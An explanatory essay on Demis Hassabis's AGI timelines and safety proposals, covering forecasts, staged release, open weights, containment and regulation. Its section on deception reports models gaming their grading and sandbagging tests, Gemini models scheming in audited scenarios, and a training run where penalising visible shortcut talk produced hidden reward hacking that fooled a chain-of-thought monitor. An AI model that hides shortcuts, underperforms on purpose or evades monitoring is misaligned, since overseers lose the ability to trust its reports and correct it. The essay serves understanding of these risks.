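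Hassabis made a similar point about Go on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2025. He said current systems could not handle a request to invent a game as good as Go, because it is too vague to turn into a task they could work on. He thought "Make a better version of yourself" had the same problem. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve computer programs, had found faster ways to multiply matrices, but people had told it exactly what to improve. Hassabis doubted that such a system could have invented the transformer.

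The proof makes the gap look smaller than it did in 2024. Proving a hard theorem usually requires inventing new concepts and intermediate conjectures, which is a form of posing problems. This is easier than what Riemann did, because each new idea can be judged by whether it brings the proof closer.

### The Einstein test and other missing abilities

Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test" for this kind of originality. In Kanchwala's account, researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

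A cut-off of 1904 would be far more demanding than one of 1911, because much of the groundwork was in print by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and had realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, which became the starting point for general relativity. He had also calculated that gravity bends light, though he got half the correct value.

The wording of the request matters too, because asking the system for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity gives away a good part of the idea. A failure would also be hard to interpret, since far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train a modern model.

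Hassabis also told Stebbings that models lack continual learning, meaning they learn little once their makers have finished training them. A model's weights stay the same however many people use it, so it doesn't improve over several months as a new employee would. Hassabis thinks the solution may resemble sleep, when the brain replays the day's memories and works some of them into what it already knows. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg suggests a similar process, in which a system first stores new information separately and later trains it into the main model.

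A long context window, which lets a model take in more text at once, partly makes up for poor memory. Hassabis called this "a bit brute force", because the user puts in everything, relevant or not. He still listed planning and consistency, two of his older complaints, as weaknesses, because models could fail at an elementary problem if someone phrased it slightly differently.

It is unclear how many of these gaps require a new invention. Hassabis told Fridman that the odds were about 50/50 that larger versions of existing methods would be enough, and that roughly half of DeepMind's resources went into new ideas. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that one or two more breakthroughs were needed. By April he was again putting the odds at 50/50.

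A forecast of 2030 plus or minus a year is too narrow if there is an even chance that AGI depends on something nobody has invented, because the invention could take a decade. Hassabis gave Patel much the same reason in 2024 for refusing to name a date.

### Other forecasts and other definitions

Legg distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI, which Hassabis does not do in his forecasts. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can. Full AGI can do everything human minds have done, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. By Legg's definition, a system that could never have posed the Riemann hypothesis might still be a minimal AGI, since hardly anyone could have posed it.

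He would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The system would first have to match typical human performance on each of perhaps thousands of tasks. A team would then spend a month or two searching for any cognitive task that people can usually do and the system can't, and the system would fail if they found one. The team could look inside the system as well as question it.

In December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that, which suggests 2031 to 2034. Hassabis's definition of AGI is closer to Legg's full version, and he now expects it in 2028 or 2029. On a like-for-like comparison, Hassabis's date is therefore earlier, although Legg is known for his early date. Legg has since raised his estimate for minimal AGI to a provisional 65% ("Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot", Digg, November 2026).

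Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has made bolder forecasts than either. In early 2025 he predicted a model as capable as a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027. At Davos a year later he thought that forecast would prove roughly right, and expected AI to be better than humans at everything in one or two years, or perhaps a little longer.

Amodei and Hassabis disagreed mainly about how far AI could speed up its own development. Amodei expected that models able to write code and do AI research would build better models, and that each generation would speed up the next. Some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code themselves. Hassabis agreed that this feedback loop could work in coding and mathematics but doubted that it would extend quickly to the natural sciences. He also said that he counts working robots, which Legg's definition leaves out, as part of AGI,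 and robots take time to build and test.

Forecasters outside the laboratories give much later dates. In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

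The milestone is broad, and a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for years. But a system with all the abilities of the human mind should be able to reach it fairly soon, so the definition probably does not explain a gap of about twenty years. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before that autumn's mathematical results, and some members might now choose earlier dates.

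### The objection from interest

The early dates come from people who lead or helped found AI companies, and who benefit if others believe them. A company that might build AGI in three years can raise money and recruit researchers more easily than one that might need thirty. Hassabis himself said at Stanford that some of his peers were far too certain and might have "ulterior motives", such as raising money.

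His own statements also serve purposes other than forecasting. He told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" language, including the line about the foothills of the singularity, to make governments and economists prepare, and a warning is more effective when the date is close. He also has an interest in saying that current AI is missing something, because he told both Fridman and Stebbings that he would back DeepMind to make any breakthrough needed.

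Lab leaders' forecasts could also be biased even if they are sincere. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start a company to build it, so their forecasts will tend to be early. Carl Shulman raised a related problem in the comments on Legg's 2009 post when he asked how Legg could be 90% confident in an 18-year window when other able researchers, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had similar estimates to his own, but admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias".

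Having a stake in a forecast does not make it false, and these forecasts have a record. Legg settled on his date long before he had a company to promote. In 2009 he wrote that most AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers for fear of being labelled cranks, so predicting an early date was more likely to damage a career than to help it.

People with less to gain have often underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one contributor points out that AI experts surveyed in 2023 did not expect AI to manage simple Python programming until 2025, although it could probably already do so at the time of the survey. Todd's comparison also suggests that such forecasts have been too slow.

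Todd's rule of thumb is to read "six months" from a company leader as six to 18 months, which roughly corrects for their optimism. The same rule stretches Hassabis's October forecast of two to three years to two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. Most of that range still falls before August 2034. The rule comes from much shorter predictions, though, and may not hold over several years.

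## Building AGI safely: what Hassabis proposed in 2024 and in 2026

In the August 2024 episode, Hassabis distinguished two dangers. People or governments might misuse AI, and an AI nearing AGI might itself start "going off the rails". He said the two problems needed different solutions but did not describe those solutions.

A safeguard against misuse can be useless against a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it, and vice versa. A company can limit misuse by checking who its customers are and training its model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model could still pursue a goal of its own even if every customer were honest. Making the model perfectly obedient would not prevent misuse, because it would also obey a terrorist who got hold of it.

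Hassabis placed himself in the middle, between famous people who saw no risk and others who saw a lot, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Hassabis gave no probability, and "the middle" covers a wide range of views.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists two kinds of risk besides the two dangers Hassabis had named. They are honest mistakes by an AI and "structural" risks, which come from the way many people, companies and AI systems interact. One example of a structural risk is a race in which each company cuts corners because its rivals do. The paper concentrates on Hassabis's original two, but by 2026 he was also worried about the race. He wrote in his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that progress was outpacing people's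 understanding of the technology.

### Releasing models in stages

Hassabis told Fry that a company should release a powerful model in three steps. First, specialists attack it to find its faults (red-teaming), then a small group of outsiders tries it in a closed test, and finally the public gets it. That way, faults should turn up while few people are exposed to them and the company can still withdraw the model.

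Google did not follow this closely with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the company published its account of the model's risks weeks after releasing it, and that one governance expert called the document "meager". The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google had broken promises it signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google had labelled the first release experimental, but the public was already using the model.

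The company was more careful with Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon*. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google at first gave outside access only to members of its Fairwind Program, more than 650 vetted organisations that defend computer systems. They received a version without the usual limits on hacking, so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government scheme for pre-release access to models.

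Staged release works better against misuse than against a model that behaves dangerously on its own. Riley reports that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the first outsiders got access. If the model itself were dangerous, the risk would have begun inside the company.

### Open weights and the one-year delay

Hassabis thought openness was almost always good, and he gave Google's publication of the transformer and AlphaFold as examples. He made an exception for technology that people can also use to do harm, including AGI. He called open release a "one-way door" because a company can cut off an abusive user when it runs the model on its own computers, but not once it has released the weights.

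Hassabis suggested, as a compromise, that laboratories might release weights only for models about a year behind the frontier. Google DeepMind was already doing roughly this with Gemma, its family of open-weight models. A year's delay would give people time to see how criminals misuse the stronger closed models and to prepare defences.

The delay protects the public only if other laboratories follow it too, because a single laboratory can undo that protection by releasing a frontier model's weights early.

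In 2024 he expected open release to become dangerous in two to four years, or when systems became more agentic. The earliest of those dates was August 2026, and agents are now widely used. In February 2025 he told Axios, in *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), that companies would build powerful agents because they were useful, and that the same agents would be more dangerous in the wrong hands. By July 2026 he was giving a shorter deadline, saying in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that within 18 months open models could have the hacking abilities that worried governments at the time, along with more serious biological and nuclear ones.

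A one-year rule would also be flawed even if everyone followed it, because it measures a model against the frontier, while the harm a model can do depends on its absolute abilities. In September 2027, the rule would let Google release the weights of a model as capable as Argon. That would be safe only if a year were long enough to fix the weaknesses such a model can find.

### Containing a system smarter than people

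Fry asked Hassabis whether anyone could contain an AGI. Hassabis said that sandboxing, running a program in a closed environment with little access to other computers, would be enough for intermediate systems when combined with normal security. He did not think it would contain an AGI smarter than people. A sandbox's designers have to anticipate what the system might try, and they cannot count on doing so if it is better than they are at finding flaws.

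This division is a problem because AI systems do not develop all their abilities at the same time. A system could become an expert in computer security long before it matched people at everything else, and ordinary security might then fail well before AGI. Google decided to give Argon to cyber defenders first, which suggests that hacking was one of the abilities that developed early.

Hassabis expected researchers to have better ideas by the time they needed them, perhaps including AI tools that monitor the next generation of AI. Google now does a version of this. Riley reports that separate monitors watch Argon's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and can stop Argon if it goes beyond what the user intended.

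*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model to behave as they intend. In case that fails, they also monitor the model and limit what it can reach and do. The paper also discusses using AI to help people judge work that is too complicated for them to check alone.

A monitor need not be as clever as the system it watches, because recognising a harmful action is often easier than planning one. This advantage may shrink as the watched system improves, and a monitor built from a similar model could have the same blind spots. The paper is still much more specific than anything Hassabis told Fry. The commentary *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* credits the company for publishing its plan, on the view that sharing a plan, good or bad, is much better than keeping it private.

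### Testing for deception first

Asked about dangerous abilities, Hassabis put deception at the top of his list, because nobody can trust a deceptive model's results on other tests. He also named agency and self-replication (a system's ability to copy itself).

An invented example shows how much deception matters. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model can help someone make a weapon. Their test detects the ability 95% of the time if the model tries its best, and it never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 5%:

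0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.05

Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that a model with the ability would deliberately fail to show it. The test then misses the ability 24% of the time, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises to about 19%:

0.5 × 0.24 / (0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5) ≈ 0.19

Repeating the test would reduce the ordinary misses if they were random, but a model that hides its ability can do so every time.

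Google organises its testing around the Frontier Safety Framework, which it first published in May 2024 and describes as a set of protocols for severe risks. When a model approaches one of the framework's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, Google has to consider stronger safeguards. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its section on weapons includes checks for deliberate underperformance and for whether the model can detect that it is being tested.

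The results are fairly reassuring about how Argon behaves, but less so about how reliably anyone can check. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found more problems in earlier models. An automated auditor simulated situations in which an agent might misbehave, and Gemini models did so in about 2–3% of them, and in up to 8% when the auditor tried to provoke misbehavior. Gemini 3 models also produced more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5 models.

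Those rates do not apply to everyday use, since the researchers chose the situations. The audit attributed much of the sabotage to excessive role-playing, but an agent with access to real systems can do the same damage whether it is playing a saboteur or pursuing a goal of its own.

Google's most useful result came from a training run in which the company accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning a reward without doing the task properly, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault.

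Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes, and loses 0.7 if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. If honest work succeeds 40% of the time, it earns 0.4 points on average. A shortcut that the model discusses earns 0.3, so the penalty discourages it. But training will favour a shortcut that the model never mentions, because it earns the full point.

This is roughly what happened, according to figures from Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The model talked about shortcuts 61% less, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the signs are a good measure of actual shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the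 penalty, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before.

It was one small run, and Google did not use the result in any product. But it supports Hassabis's reason for putting deception first, because a monitor that only read this model's reasoning would have reported an improvement. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. Hassabis had complained in 2024 that tests of this kind were missing.

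### Regulation in 2024, and the case against waiting

Hassabis wanted governments to start with the laws they already had. Regulators in health and transport had updated their rules for the internet and mobile phones, and he thought they could do the same for AI. Meanwhile, he wanted governments to learn to test frontier models. He thought new rules for those models might make sense "in a couple years time", once the risks were clearer.

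Hassabis argued that rules written five years earlier would have covered the wrong technology. The drafting of the European Union's AI Act supports this. The European Commission's April 2021 draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as hiring or policing. A chatbot built on a large language model has no single intended use, so legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act in 2024.

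In his notes on the episode, Stein-Perlman found Hassabis reasonable but was disappointed that he said so little about risks and safety plans. Stein-Perlman also objected to what he called a "sit tight and assess" approach. He thought governments could already license large training runs under a system that would not go out of date, prepare ways to pause development, and require laboratories to disclose more about dangerous abilities.

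Licensing avoids much of Hassabis's objection, because a rule that covers any training run above a certain amount of computing applies whether the result is a chatbot, an agent or something nobody has thought of. The threshold would need regular changes, since better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing, but updating it is a much smaller change than rewriting a law around a new technology.

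Events in June 2026 also favoured Stein-Perlman, because waiting had left the US government to improvise. It used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Axios reports that there were no established rules for doing this, and that Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

### From a "CERN for AI" to a standards body

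Hassabis told Fry that a "CERN for AI" was still the best path for the last few years before AGI. European governments founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 and fund it jointly. In his version, scientists from many countries would work out together which AGI designs were safe. Different countries and people could then have their own systems based on those designs.

A joint project is attractive because its participants have no rival to race against. But it would require companies and governments to give up their lead in a technology they consider decisive. Hassabis did not explain to Fry how to persuade them.

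In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The essay does not mention CERN.

The new body would work as follows:

1. It would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model above certain scores as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether its weights were open or closed. Less capable models, for example from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.
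2. Laboratories would voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test the model for skills in hacking, biological weapons and other dangerous fields. It would also look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
4. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States.
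5. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Laboratories would at first be consulted on the tests, which creates an obvious conflict of interest.

Hassabis wants the body to eventually develop its own secret tests, so that companies cannot train their models to pass them. He also told Axios that independent experts should hold a majority on the board. The exemption for weaker models partly addresses another common suspicion, that large companies ask for regulation to burden small competitors.

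FINRA's power comes from a law that requires most stockbrokers to join it. The standards body would begin without such a law, and even with one, courts might limit what a private organisation can do. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. According to Axios, Amodei instead proposes a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block unsafe models itself.

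The plan also has gaps that follow from Hassabis's own arguments. Testing before release does not cover a model that a lab is already using internally. Barring an open-weight model from the American market would not stop anyone from downloading it elsewhere. A model that deliberately underperformed might score too low to count as a frontier model.

A slowdown would be the hardest part to carry out. Hassabis does not specify what evidence would trigger one or how long it would last. A slowdown would also require developers outside the United States to cooperate, since they could otherwise use the time to catch up.

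### What came of the proposal

Hassabis wanted the body to be operating by the end of 2026. He told Axios that he had briefed the Trump administration, European officials and other laboratory leaders, and that the administration's response was "very positive".

Some voluntary testing had begun before Hassabis published his plan. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. The scheme that Google joined with Argon in September was also voluntary.

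These arrangements resemble the first stage of Hassabis's plan. He also wanted one body to set the same tests for everyone, and a way to turn voluntary testing into a legal requirement.

In the October profile that Kanchwala summarises, Hassabis said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and argued against writing rules before people understood the technology better. The same month, at a summit in Dublin, he reportedly warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their standards. The Irish Times reported in *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) that he wanted to balance regulating AI with seizing its opportunities.

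The October remark fits the order of steps in his essay, where tests become compulsory only after they have been shown to work, but it fits less well with the essay's urgency. He wrote in July that the technology is advancing faster than people can understand it. If so, waiting for better understanding could mean waiting until after AGI, which he now expects in two to three years.

The remark is also hard to reconcile with what he said about open weights. An imperfect rule may well be better than none when a mistake is permanent, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, although it may do so slowly and after real harm to useful research.

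Hassabis has continued to support regulation in general terms. On 1 December 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human instruction. According to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026), Hassabis shared the statement and called the regulation and governance of AI very important.
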